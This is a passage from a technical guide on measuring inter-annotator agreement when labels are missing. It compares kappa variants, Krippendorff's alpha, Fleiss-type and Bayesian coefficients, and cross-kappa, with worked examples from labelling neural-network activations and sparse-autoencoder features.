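With three or more annotators, a researcher can use every activation that has at least two labels, but must decide how much weight to give each one. In *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022) calculate the share of each item's label pairs that match, then take a weighted average over the items. They prove that missing labels don't bias this average as long as the number of labels an item receives is unrelated to how well people agree on it. The choice of weights then affects only how much the score varies from sample to sample. They note that the condition fails if difficult items are more likely to have missing labels.

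When it fails, the weights change the score itself. If five annotators label the 100 easy and hard activations at the same rates as before, an easy activation gets an average of 4.75 labels and about nine pairs of labels, while a hard one gets 2.5 labels and 2.5 pairs.

| How much each activation counts | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Equally, if it has two or more labels | 0.76 |
| In proportion to its labels | 0.80 |
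| In proportion to its pairs of labels | 0.84 |
| Only if all five labelled it | 0.89 |
| True agreement | 0.74 |

Pooling all the pairs of labels gives 0.84, the same as for two annotators, so recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error. Averaging the scores of all pairs of annotators, as Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did, gives much the same result. Equal weights come closest to the true score, but still leave out seven or eight hard activations that have fewer than two labels.

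Researchers can easily test whether skipped activations are related to agreement by comparing the scores from equal weights and pair weights. The two scores should be about the same if the skips are unrelated to agreement, so a difference too large to be chance means that they are related.

### When annotators skip more on one network than another

Skipping can change which of two networks people appear to interpret more consistently if it inflates one network's score more than the other's. Suppose network X is the one in the first example, with a true agreement of 0.74 and a score of 0.84 after skipping. Network Y has 75 easy activations and 25 hard ones, and the annotators label all of them, perhaps because the interface has no skip button. Its true agreement and its score are both 0.80. Network X therefore scores higher, although true agreement is higher for Y. Reporting coverage beside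 each score (77% and 100%) would at least let readers see that the two scores may not be comparable.

Studies that compare sparse autoencoders avoid much of this problem by collecting an answer for every feature. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared a new design with a standard one. Five raters each judged one feature from each design at every location the study examined in a language model, 150 features in all, without knowing which design a feature came from. They answered yes, maybe or no when asked if each feature was interpretable, so an unclear feature counted against its design instead of dropping out. In *Jumping Ahead*, each rater also judged a feature from every autoencoder, in random order, and the designs scored about the same. These studies compared how many features people could interpret rather than how well people agreed, but the same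 safeguards would work for agreement.

The features a researcher excludes can also favour one method. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a percentage that leaves out "dead" features, which almost never respond. Suppose two autoencoders have 1,000 features each. The first has 400 dead features, and people can interpret 80% of the rest. The second has no dead features, and people can interpret 70%. The first has the higher percentage, even though it has only 480 interpretable features and the second has 700.

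### Checking agreement by coverage and by activation strength

With several annotators, the simplest check is to group the activations by how many people labelled them and calculate agreement within each group. For the easy and hard activations with five annotators, the result would be:

| Labels per activation | Activations (approximate) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.76 |
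| 3 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 1 | 7 | unknown |

Agreement is lower here on activations with fewer labels, which suggests that people skipped the activations they would have disagreed about. If agreement didn't vary with the number of labels, the missing labels would probably be harmless, at least among activations with two or more labels. This check doesn't cover activations with no labels, and the bird study had many of these.

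Grouping by annotator is less useful. In *MentalManip* (2024), 17 people judged whether conversations contained manipulation. Those who were more confident on average did not agree with the others more often (rank correlation −0.21, which could easily be chance). An annotator who skips very few activations may be more willing to commit to a label rather than less careful.

With only two annotators, every usable activation has two labels, so the researcher needs another measure of difficulty. Activation strength works well because it is available for every activation, including the skipped ones. The researcher divides the activations into bands from weak to strong and reports coverage and agreement for each. If both rise with strength, the overall score is too high, but if only coverage rises, skipping weak activations hasn't inflated it.

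Troiano and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in text. Three annotators judged whether each of 700 sentences was emotional and, if so, how strongly. A version of kappa for several annotators rose from 0.04 at the lowest intensity to 0.20 and then 0.30 at the highest. But the same annotators rated intensity, and only for sentences they considered emotional, so the two measures were not independent. Activation strength doesn't depend on the annotators' judgments, but it may be a poor guide to difficulty, since a strong response to a patch of background is still hard to name.

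Response time can help with such cases if the software records it for skips as well as labels. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each item in a set of conversations, and the items they disagreed on took nearly one standard deviation longer than the unanimous ones. The researchers first adjusted for each person's usual pace, which ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds, and capped very long times that probably reflected breaks.

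Researchers can also test whether skip rates differ between layers or strength bands by more than chance. Baccini and colleagues ran a similar test across research fields for the second Italian experiment, in which some reviewers had refused to score their articles. Missing reviews ranged from 1% of articles in physics to 15% in medicine, and chance could not plausibly explain the differences. Unequal skipping distorts overall agreement only if agreement also differs between the groups, so researchers need to compare both skip rates and agreement.

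## Cohen's kappa with missing labels: delete, recode or reuse

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators' labels for each activation, so a researcher must decide how to handle missing labels. De Raadt and colleagues describe three options. The researcher can delete every activation that lacks a label, recode missing labels as an extra category, or measure observed agreement on the activations both annotators labelled but reuse the labels from the other activations when estimating chance agreement.

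### The three formulas

All three options keep the formula κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) and change only how the researcher calculates Po and Pe.

Listwise deletion keeps the J activations that both annotators labelled and applies the ordinary kappa to them:

Po = matches / J

Pe = Σ (aᵢ / J)(bᵢ / J)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of jointly labelled activations that A and B put in category i, and Σ sums over the categories. De Raadt and colleagues think this is probably the most common approach.

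The blank-as-category version keeps all N activations. Two blanks count as a match, and a blank against a label counts as a mismatch:

Po = (matches + activations that both left blank) / N

Pe = Σ (Aᵢ / N)(Bᵢ / N), with "blank" as one of the categories

The capital letters Aᵢ and Bᵢ count everything that each annotator put in category i, whether or not the other annotator labelled it.

The third version comes from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet, in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability, 4th Edition* (2014), takes observed agreement from the jointly labelled activations but category frequencies from all the labels:

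Po = matches / J

Pe = Σ (Aᵢ / nA)(Bᵢ / nB), leaving out blanks

where nA and nB are the total numbers of labels that A and B gave. Activations that neither annotator labelled have no effect. The extra labels are there to give a more precise estimate of how often each person uses each category.

In the first section's example of 100 activations, the annotators agreed on 60, disagreed on 10, and both left 10 blank. Only one of them labelled the other 20.

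| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 60/70 = 0.857 | (35/70)² + (35/70)² = 0.500 | 0.714 |
| Blank as category | (60 + 10)/100 = 0.700 | 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20² = 0.362 | 0.530 |
| Gwet's | 60/70 = 0.857 | (43/80)² + (37/80)² = 0.503 | 0.713 |

The blank-as-category score is much lower because the 20 activations that only one annotator labelled now count as disagreements, and the 10 that both left blank only partly offset them. Gwet's version gives nearly the same score as deletion, although 16 of the 20 single labels were "wing". Including the single labels raises each annotator's share of "wing" labels from 50% to 54%, and chance agreement hardly changes when two categories are that close to even.

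The 2012 and 2014 editions of Gwet's handbook misprint the formula for his version of kappa. In simulations they left out of their article, de Raadt and colleagues found that the misprinted formula often makes kappa much too high. Gwet has since posted a correction to page 46 of the fourth edition, and the formula above is the corrected one. Klein's kappaetc command for the statistics program Stata implements Gwet's methods, including those for missing values. Software that implements Gwet's version correctly should give a kappa of 0.713 for the table above.

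### When the categories are lopsided

Gwet's version can differ more from deletion when one category is rare. The previous section described 80 wings and 20 heads, with annotators who name the right part 90% of the time and skip one part more than the other. The three versions give:

| Skipping | Deletion | Gwet's | Blank as category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Each skips half the wings | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
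| Each skips half the heads | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When annotators skip heads, Gwet's version recovers about half of what deletion loses. Each annotator labelled half of the heads, but the jointly labelled activations include only a quarter of them, so the full set of labels gives a better estimate of how common heads are. That estimate is still too low, and Gwet's version can't correct for labels that nobody gave.

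The blank-as-category score depends heavily on whether the annotators skip the same activations, even when their agreement on the activations they both labelled stays the same. Suppose A and B keep their 70 jointly labelled activations from the main example, with the same 60 matches. If both skip the other 30, the score rises to 0.85. If A skips 15 of the 30 and B skips the other 15, and the labels on these 30 are split about evenly between wings and heads, the score falls to 0.35.

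### The 2019 simulation

De Raadt and colleagues tested the three versions of kappa on data where they knew the right answer. They started with eight complete tables of 100 units each, four with two categories and four with three. Kappa was about 0.80 in half the tables and about 0.40 in the other half. In only half the tables did the two raters use the categories equally often. They then removed 5% to 30% of each rater's labels, calculated the three kappas, and repeated this 10,000 times for each condition.

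The table below gives the average error for a two-category table with a true kappa of 0.80, when both raters have missing labels.

| Labels that can go missing | Share missing | Deletion | Gwet's | Blank as category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 10% | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.244 |
| Any | 30% | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.505 |
| First category only | 10% | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.132 |
| First category only | 30% | −0.011 | +0.005 | −0.277 |

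In the first two rows, labels are missing completely at random. Deletion works well in this case, with an average error of at most about 0.003 across all eight tables. Treating blanks as a category lowers a kappa of 0.80 to 0.30. The error was about half as large when the true kappa was 0.40, because the annotators agreed less to begin with.

The size of this error follows from the formula. If each annotator leaves a share m of the activations blank at random, the blank-as-category kappa becomes approximately

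(1 − m)²(Po − Pe) / (1 − m² − (1 − m)²Pe)

With Po = 0.9, Pe = 0.5 and m = 0.1, this gives a kappa of 0.55. Only 10% of each person's labels are missing, but 18 activations in 100 have exactly one label, and each counts as a disagreement. A researcher who gives annotators different batches to save time should not use this version, because the score would mostly measure how the batches overlapped.

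A single study's score can be imprecise even when the average error is near zero. With a true kappa of 0.40 and 30% of labels missing for both raters, the deletion score was typically about 0.1 too high or too low. Gwet's version uses more labels but was generally no more precise in this simulation, and it was slightly less precise for one lopsided table.

### When only one category goes missing

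In the other half of the simulation, only labels in the first category could go missing, as if annotators sometimes withheld "wing" but never "head". Deletion still did well, although these labels were missing not at random. If A withholds 30% of her "wing" labels, she withholds the same share whether B said "wing" or "head". Deletion therefore removes the same proportion of the activations that both called wing and of those that only A called wing. The association between the two annotators stays equally strong, and kappa changes mainly because "wing" labels become rarer.

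The largest error for deletion was 0.061, in a table where only rater A had missing labels. A put 73 of the 100 units in the first category and B put only 40 there, and in all 33 disagreements A chose the first category and B the second. Deleting some of A's first-category labels therefore removed a larger share of the disagreements than of the agreements, which raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.46. Gwet's version was 0.048 too high in the same condition.

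These tests were fairly mild, because the first category made up between 28% and 73% of each rater's labels and no more than 30% of its labels went missing. In the lopsided example above, which has a rarer category and more skipping, deletion is off by 0.25.

### Why the advice to delete does not cover hard activations

De Raadt and colleagues recommend deletion if labels are missing completely at random or missing not at random. Taken literally, the second condition includes annotators who skip items they find hard. But they simulated only one kind of missingness not at random, in which every label in the first category had the same chance of being missing, whether or not the other rater agreed with it. They did not tie missingness to difficulty. They are more careful in their discussion than in their recommendation, and say that kappa might behave differently under other patterns.

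The previous section's example has 60 easy and 40 hard activations, which annotators label at different rates. If wings and heads were equally common, kappa would be 0.48 with no blanks. Deletion gives 0.68, an error more than three times the largest in the simulation. Gwet's version also gives 0.68, because it can adjust only for the mix of wings and heads, which skipping hard activations doesn't change. The blank-as-category version gives 0.44, which is close because two errors nearly cancel. It leaves out the same hard activations, which raises the score, but it also counts every activation with only one label as a disagreement, which lowers it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel in a real study.

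The same research group later ran a simulation in which labels were more likely to be missing on harder units. In *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data*, Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues (2025) studied weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two ordered grades are close. (The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.841 on their five-point plausibility grades.) Each set of 100 units had an easier half, on which the raters agreed well, and a harder half, on which they agreed less. Labels went missing at rates of 5% to 15% in the easier half and 15% to 45% in the harder half. Deletion and Gwet's version both overestimated weighted kappa by about 0.02 to 0.03.

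That error looks too small for the missing-label rates that the article gives. With 15% of each rater's labels missing on the easier units and 45% on the harder ones, both raters would label about 72% of the easier units but only 30% of the harder ones. For the first starting table, which has a true kappa of 0.80, deletion should then give about 0.88. That is an error of 0.08, but the article reports 0.026. The reported errors also barely grow as more labels go missing. They would fit two rates that stayed about ten percentage points apart, so the simulation may have used a smaller gap than the article describes. Warrens and colleagues nevertheless no longer recommend deletion as the default, and prefer Gwet's version or multiple imputation, which a later section covers.

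Some researchers use deletion even when they know that people skip hard items. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge whether language models had answered medical questions correctly. They calculated kappa for each of the 45 pairs of physicians using only the answers on which neither abstained, and the average was 0.612. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

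Deletion probably did little harm to that average. The hardest questions made up 4.2% of the full set of 3,800. If two physicians abstained independently at the median rates, those questions would make up about 3.4% of the ones both judged. Deletion could affect individual pairs more, because about a quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of the hardest answers. Annotators in the bird study skipped far more, so deletion could cause much more error there.

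### When a blank is a judgement

Treating blanks as a category makes sense when a blank means that the annotator looked at the activation and judged that it shows nothing nameable. The blank then amounts to the label "noise", so two annotators disagree if one leaves an activation blank and the other labels it "wing". Deleting the activation would hide that disagreement.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to images in which annotators mark objects. If an annotator never received an image, the cell is missing data. If she received it but did not mark an object that someone else marked, her answer becomes a category called "no object" and counts as a disagreement. The rule assumes that annotators find every object in the images they receive. For activations, it would assume that an annotator labels everything she can name, which is false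 if she ran out of time or, as in the bird study, had too few similar highlights to make a group.

Other blanks reflect limits of the annotator or the label list. Philipp and colleagues told physicians to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, so two abstentions on the same answer don't count as agreement about it. Warrens and colleagues mention raters who leave a blank because none of the categories fits. Such a blank is a judgement that the item is "something else" rather than "nothing", and it needs its own category.

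Recording why annotators left blanks can change kappa considerably. Suppose that in the main example both annotators gave noise as their reason for skipping the same ten activations, while the 20 blanks opposite a label were due to time limits. The researcher should then keep "noise" as a third category and delete the 20 activations affected by time limits. The annotators match on 70 of the remaining 80, and kappa is 0.79, compared with 0.71 if all the blanks are deleted and 0.53 if they all count as noise.

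A "nothing nameable" answer can be wrong. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two raters together examined 30 features from each autoencoder and decided whether each had a clear explanation. The paper notes that they may have missed abstract features that were hard to spot. If two annotators both miss such a feature, the version of kappa that treats blanks as a category counts this as agreement. The same happens when two annotators give the same wrong name, but the problem matters more when shared blanks are common, because they can then account for much of the kappa.

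Some researchers, including Baccini and colleagues, count a blank as a mismatch even when both annotators left one. This stricter version gives 0.41 in the main example. In the first Italian experiment, where the citation formula gave no score for about 17% of the articles, agreement between the formula and the reviewers was 0.34 with deletion, 0.36 with Gwet's version and 0.23 with the strict version. Baccini and colleagues take the 0.23 as a sign that dropping the inconclusive articles inflated the official result.

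The drop from 0.34 to 0.23 is weak evidence that the inconclusive articles were harder. The reviewers scored every article in that experiment, so no article had two blanks, and the strict version works like the blank-as-category one. When de Raadt and colleagues removed 15% to 20% of one rater's labels at random, the blank-as-category version lowered a kappa of 0.40 by 0.08 to 0.13. The Italian figure could therefore have fallen this far even if the inconclusive articles were no harder than the others. The reviewers' lower agreement with each other on those articles is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts blanks.

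Researchers should choose how to treat blanks before they see the scores, since the choice can move kappa from 0.53 to 0.79 in the same data. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from the fifth edition of Gwet's handbook, calls it malpractice to add dummy categories just to raise a coefficient. A "noise" category is legitimate if annotators could choose it while labelling. If the researcher adds it afterwards and the table doesn't record why each cell is blank, nobody can tell how many blanks belong in it.

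## Coefficients that use every activation with two or more labels

With three or more annotators, a researcher can calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair, or keep only the activations that everyone labelled, which may leave very few. Several other coefficients use every activation that has at least two labels, whoever gave them. In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, annotators A, B and C label six activations as wing (W) or head (H), and a dash in the table marks a missing label.

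| Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W | – |
| 2 | W | W | W |
| 3 | H | – | H |
| 4 | H | W | H |
| 5 | – | – | W |
| 6 | H | H | – |

Only activations 2 and 4 have all three labels. Activations 1, 3 and 6 each have two matching labels, and activation 5 has one label.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The best-known of these coefficients is alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for studies in which people classify the content of texts. It starts from disagreement rather than agreement:

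α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement to expect by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation in steps.

The researcher first finds the pairable values, the labels that share an activation with at least one other label. C's label is the only one for activation 5, so the researcher drops it. That leaves 12 pairable labels, six W and six H.

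Next, the researcher lists the pairs of labels within each activation, counting each pair in both orders. Activation 1 has two labels, which make two ordered pairs, and activation 2 has three labels, which make six. Each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of labels on that activation, so activation 1 adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the total and activation 2 adds 6 × 1/2 = 3. With this weight, every label counts once, however many others it is compared with. Without it, activation 2 would count three times as much as activation 1, despite having only one more label.

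The weighted pairs go into a table called the coincidence matrix:

| | W | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| H | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Activations 1 and 2 supply the five W–W pairs. Activations 3 and 6 supply four of the five H–H pairs, and activation 4 supplies the fifth and both mismatches.

A distance function then sets how much each mismatch counts. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For graded ratings, it can grow with the gap between grades, and for free-text names, it can measure how different the texts are. Later sections cover both of these cases.

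Observed disagreement is 2/12, or 0.167. Chance disagreement, De, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 12, without replacement, differ. Of the 12 × 11 = 132 possible draws, 72 give one W and one H, so De is 72/132, or 0.545. Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.545, or about 0.69.

If the researcher kept only activations 2 and 4, there would be four W labels and two H labels. Do would be 2/6, De would be 16/30, and alpha would be 0.375. Alpha is higher with the three partly labelled activations included because the labels within each one match. Six activations are far too few to show which value is more accurate.

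With only two annotators, alpha uses the same data as kappa with deletion, because labels can be paired only on activations that both annotators labelled. In the first section's example of 100 activations, alpha is 0.716 and kappa with deletion is 0.714.

Krippendorff's example has four observers, 12 units, five categories and seven blanks, and its alpha is 0.743. Keeping only the eight fully labelled units would give 0.65. The four observers put one unit in four different categories, and dropping only that unit from the full data would raise alpha to 0.86.

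Krippendorff lists the lack of a minimum sample size among alpha's advantages. The formula works on small tables, but the result is imprecise. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.459 to 1 for the same 12 units. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, calculates 0.42 to 1 when treating only the units as a sample, and 0.31 to 1 when treating the observers as a sample too. A researcher who wants to know how well other annotators would agree, not just the ones in the study, needs Gwet's wider interval.

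### Sparse Probability of Agreement

Nørregaard and Derczynski call their weighted average, described earlier, Sparse Probability of Agreement. It has no chance correction, and estimates how often two randomly chosen annotators would agree on a randomly chosen item. The agreement on activation i is the share of its label pairs that match:

Pᵢ = Σ nᵢc(nᵢc − 1) / (nᵢ(nᵢ − 1))

where nᵢ is the number of labels on the activation, nᵢc is the number in category c, and Σ sums over the categories. The overall score gives each activation with two or more labels a weight kᵢ:

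P = Σ kᵢPᵢ / Σ kᵢ

In the small table, Pᵢ is 1/3 for activation 4 and 1 for activations 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the score depends on how much weight activation 4 gets.

| Weight of each activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) / 5 | 0.87 |
| Number of labels | (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 12 | 0.83 |
| Number of pairs | (1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 9 | 0.78 |

The middle score equals 1 − Do from the calculation of alpha, since alpha also weights activations by their labels.

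Deleting labels at random doesn't change the expected score. Suppose a server fault deletes one of activation 4's three labels, H, W and H. The remaining two labels match if it deletes the W, but not if it deletes either H. The agreement is 1 in one case and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3, the same as before the deletion.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose an activation has n labels and a share P of its pairs match. Each label belongs to n − 1 pairs, and on average P(n − 1) of them match. Deleting a label at random removes its pairs, so the expected share of matches among the remaining pairs is still P. The same holds for each further deletion until two labels remain.

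The proof assumes both that the number of labels on an item is unrelated to how well people agree on it and that labels go missing at random within each item. If B had been unsure about activation 4 and left it blank instead of writing W, only the two matching labels would remain, and every version of the score would be 1.

Differences in how much each annotator labels can cause a similar error even if nobody skips hard activations. Suppose A and B always agree with each other, and C agrees with each of them half the time. If all three label everything, the average agreement between two annotators is 0.67. If C labels only a random tenth of the activations, only A and B label the rest, and the equally weighted score rises to 0.97. The score rises because the missing labels are all C's, even though the number of labels on an activation is unrelated to its difficulty.

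Averaging the scores of the three pairs (1, 0.5 and 0.5) would still give 0.67. When some annotators label far more activations than others, researchers should therefore report the average over pairs as well, if both annotators in each pair labelled enough of the same activations.

Nørregaard and Derczynski tested how much the choice of weights affects precision by repeatedly drawing random samples of labels from four public datasets. One dataset contained 4,553 tweets about the Brazilian stock market. Its creators had written that they could not measure agreement because their annotators had labelled different sets of tweets. The choice of weights made relatively little difference to the variance. Weighting each item by its number of labels minus one worked well on all four datasets. This weighting gives 0.81 for the small table.

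Equal weights came closest to the true agreement in the earlier example of skipped hard activations, and these tests suggest they reduce precision only slightly.

### Why chance correction brings back some bias

Putting Sparse Probability of Agreement into kappa's formula corrects it for chance but makes the estimate slightly biased, even when labels are missing completely at random. Nørregaard and Derczynski give two reasons for the bias.

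One source of bias is that the formula divides by 1 − Pe, which the researcher has to estimate from the available labels. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Suppose 1 − Pe is truly 0.4, but the estimate is 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half. If observed disagreement is 0.1, the corrected score should be 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. The two estimates give scores of 0.67 and 0.80, which average 0.73.

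The other reason is that observed and chance agreement come from the same labels, so their errors are related. Complete tables have this problem too. Doubling the number of items roughly halves the bias from dividing, so the bias hardly matters with several hundred activations, but it can matter with the 16 to 25 features that pairs of experts shared in the study by Kim and colleagues.

### Fleiss-type coefficients with varying numbers of annotators

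Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, is the usual chance-corrected score for more than two annotators. It takes the average share of matching pairs as observed agreement. For chance agreement, it pools everyone's labels, finds the share in each category, and adds the squares of those shares. Pooling treats the annotators as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own category shares.

The original formula requires the same number of labels on every item. Researchers have extended it to varying numbers of labels in different ways, which can give quite different scores.

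*TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) describes a web tool for grading facts that software has extracted from text. Its version gives equal weight to every item with two or more labels and calculates chance agreement from the labels on those items. Gwet's version also weights those items equally, but includes items with a single label when estimating chance agreement.

Moons and Vandervieren weight items by their number of pairs and use all the labels to calculate chance agreement. Their coefficient also lets an annotator choose several categories for one item, which would suit a highlight that covers both a wing and an eye. For each category, two annotators agree if both or neither chose it.

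| Coefficient | Weights for observed agreement | Labels used for chance agreement | Score for the six activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamichhane and Yue | Equal | 12 pairable | 0.73 |
| Gwet's Fleiss' kappa | Equal | All 13 | 0.73 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | By labels | 12 pairable | 0.69 |
| Moons and Vandervieren | By pairs | All 13 | 0.55 |

Most of the difference comes from the weights. The single label on activation 5 barely affects chance agreement, which is about 0.5 in every row. Single labels would matter more if the table had many of them and most fell in one category.

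A reader therefore can't tell from the name "Fleiss' kappa" alone what a researcher calculated. Nørregaard and Derczynski mention a dataset of statements about media bias with nine to 12 labels each, whose creators reported Fleiss' kappa without explaining how they handled the varying numbers. When the numbers vary this little, the choice probably matters less than it does in the small table. On Krippendorff's 12 units, most of which have four labels, Gwet reports 0.761 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.743 for alpha.

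Alpha itself is almost a Fleiss-type coefficient. Moss (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients*, gives the relation for complete data:

α = κ + (1 − κ) / N

where N is the total number of labels. It also holds for incomplete data if κ weights activations by their labels and both coefficients use only the pairable ones. In the small table, κ is then 0.667 and N is 12, which gives 0.694. With 1,000 labels, the two would differ by no more than about 0.001, so a large gap between alpha and a published Fleiss' kappa must come from the weights or from which labels went into the calculation.

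### Van Oest and Girard's Bayesian coefficient

Estimates of chance agreement are least reliable when labels are few and one category is rare. In *Weighting Schemes and Incomplete Data*, Van Oest and Girard (2021) estimate the category shares with a Bayesian method, which combines the observed labels with a prior, or starting assumption. Their uniform prior coefficient uses a prior equivalent to one imaginary label in each category.

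*R/categorical_vanoest_irsq.R* (2022), part of Girard's software for calculating agreement, weights observed agreement by pairs. It adds the imaginary labels to all the real ones, including single labels, before calculating chance agreement. The small table has seven W and six H, so the counts become eight and seven. Chance agreement is (8/15)² + (7/15)² = 0.502, and the coefficient is (0.778 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.55.

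The imaginary labels make little difference there because the categories are nearly even. If two annotators instead both say "wing" for 46 of 50 activations and disagree on the other four, Fleiss' kappa is −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although they agree 92% of the time. The uniform prior coefficient is 0.14, because the imaginary labels slightly raise the estimated share of heads. With ten times as many activations in the same proportions, it would be −0.02, since two imaginary labels have little effect when added to a thousand real ones.

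In van Oest and Girard's simulations, the uniform prior coefficient tended to perform best, particularly when one category was much larger than the others. Its advantage over Fleiss' kappa often grew as more labels went missing, although this depended on whether labels were missing selectively.

Moss's simulations favoured the simpler Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. Van Oest and Girard, who call it the S-coefficient, found that it often did much worse than their own coefficient, though it sometimes did better when samples were small, labels were missing and near misses received partial credit. Moss's study covers only complete tables, so it doesn't show which coefficient is better when labels are missing.

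Both coefficients come from a model in which an annotator either knows the right category or guesses, and both estimate how often the two members of a pair both know it. Moss shows that Brennan–Prediger is correct if guessers pick every category equally often, while a Fleiss-type coefficient is correct if they pick each category in proportion to its overall frequency. Someone unsure about a bird highlight would probably guess a common part such as "wing", which favours the Fleiss type.

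This interpretation assumes that each item has one correct category, so Moss excludes problems such as agreement between film reviewers. There may be a right answer to whether a highlight covers a wing, but there may be none when annotators choose between calling a feature "plural nouns" and "mathematical objects". If there is no right answer, the coefficient is still a chance-corrected score, but it doesn't measure how often annotators knew the answer.

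The length of the category list also affects these coefficients. If the annotators in the small table had chosen from ten categories but used only two, the uniform prior coefficient would rise from 0.55 to 0.71 and Brennan–Prediger from 0.56 to 0.75, while alpha would not change. Researchers should therefore fix the list before labelling starts and report its length.

The software package that contains this code, *agreement* (Girard, 2022), gives a value of 0.716 for van Oest and Girard's coefficient on Krippendorff's 12 units, slightly below alpha's 0.743. Both confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 1.

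### Comparing two groups of annotators

A researcher may want to know whether two groups with no members in common agree, such as interpretability researchers and paid crowd workers, when most people labelled only a few activations. Pooling all the labels would mix agreement within the groups with agreement between them. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduced cross-kappa, a coefficient that uses only pairs with one label from each group.

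This coefficient has the same form as alpha, 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement. To find the observed disagreement, the researcher compares every label from one group with every label from the other on each activation and calculates the share of mismatches. The researcher then averages these shares, weighting each activation by its total number of labels. Chance disagreement is the share of mismatches when every label from one group is compared with every label from the other, regardless of the activation. If each group gives exactly one label per activation, the coefficient equals Cohen's kappa.

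Suppose that in the small table A and B are researchers and C is a student. Both groups labelled activations 2, 3 and 4, which have three, two and three labels. The groups differ only on activation 4, where C agrees with A but not with B, so observed disagreement is 3/8 × 1/2 = 0.19. On these activations the researchers gave three W and two H, and the student gave one W and two H, so chance disagreement is 0.53 and cross-kappa is about 0.65. Activations 1 and 6 have two labels each but are excluded because both labels came from the researchers.

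Wong and colleagues collected about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos from participants in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, and applied the method to them. The table below gives three of their comparisons. The last column shows cross-kappa divided by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal agreement.

| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
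|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For contentment, annotators within each city agreed fairly well, but there was no detectable agreement between the cities. Recruiting in only one city would have hidden this difference. Interpretability researchers could likewise miss disagreement if all their annotators come from one laboratory and share its naming habits.

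The figures for awe show why the normalised score is useful. Annotators within each city hardly agreed with each other, so a cross-kappa of 0.08 doesn't necessarily mean the cities conflicted. Relative to the agreement within each city, the two groups were fairly similar. However, the normalised score is unreliable when internal agreement is close to zero, because small errors in the divisor then change it a lot.

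The missing-data version of cross-kappa uses activations with at least one label from each group, while a group's internal agreement uses activations with at least two labels from that group. Cross-kappa and the two internal agreement figures can therefore come from different activations. If one group skipped the hard activations, its internal agreement may be calculated on an easier set than cross-kappa. Researchers can avoid this by calculating all three figures on activations with at least two labels from each group, if there are enough. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals for cross-kappa to future work and suggest estimating them by resampling the data in the meantime.

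### What "handles missing data" means

Software manuals and papers often recommend alpha because it handles missing data. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains that alpha does this "by simply omitting those cases when counting pairwise judgments". *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality for medical AI, describes alpha as "accounting for chance agreement and missing data", which a reader could take to mean that alpha corrects for missing labels in the way it corrects for chance. Moons and Vandervieren warn that their formulas assume labels are missing completely at random, because the formulas treat the available labels as representative of the full set.

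The earlier example of five annotators who label nearly all the easy activations but only half of the hard ones shows how much the assumption matters. If wings and heads are equally common among both kinds, the chance-corrected scores are:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No blanks | 0.48 |
| Fleiss-type, equal weights | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 |
| Van Oest and Girard, or Moons and Vandervieren | 0.68 |
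| Only activations that all five labelled | 0.78 |

All the methods that use partly labelled activations do better than keeping only the fully labelled ones, because they include many of the hard activations that would otherwise be dropped. But they still give too much weight to the easy ones, and alpha is 0.60 when the true score is 0.48. More activations would narrow the confidence interval around 0.60 but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.48.

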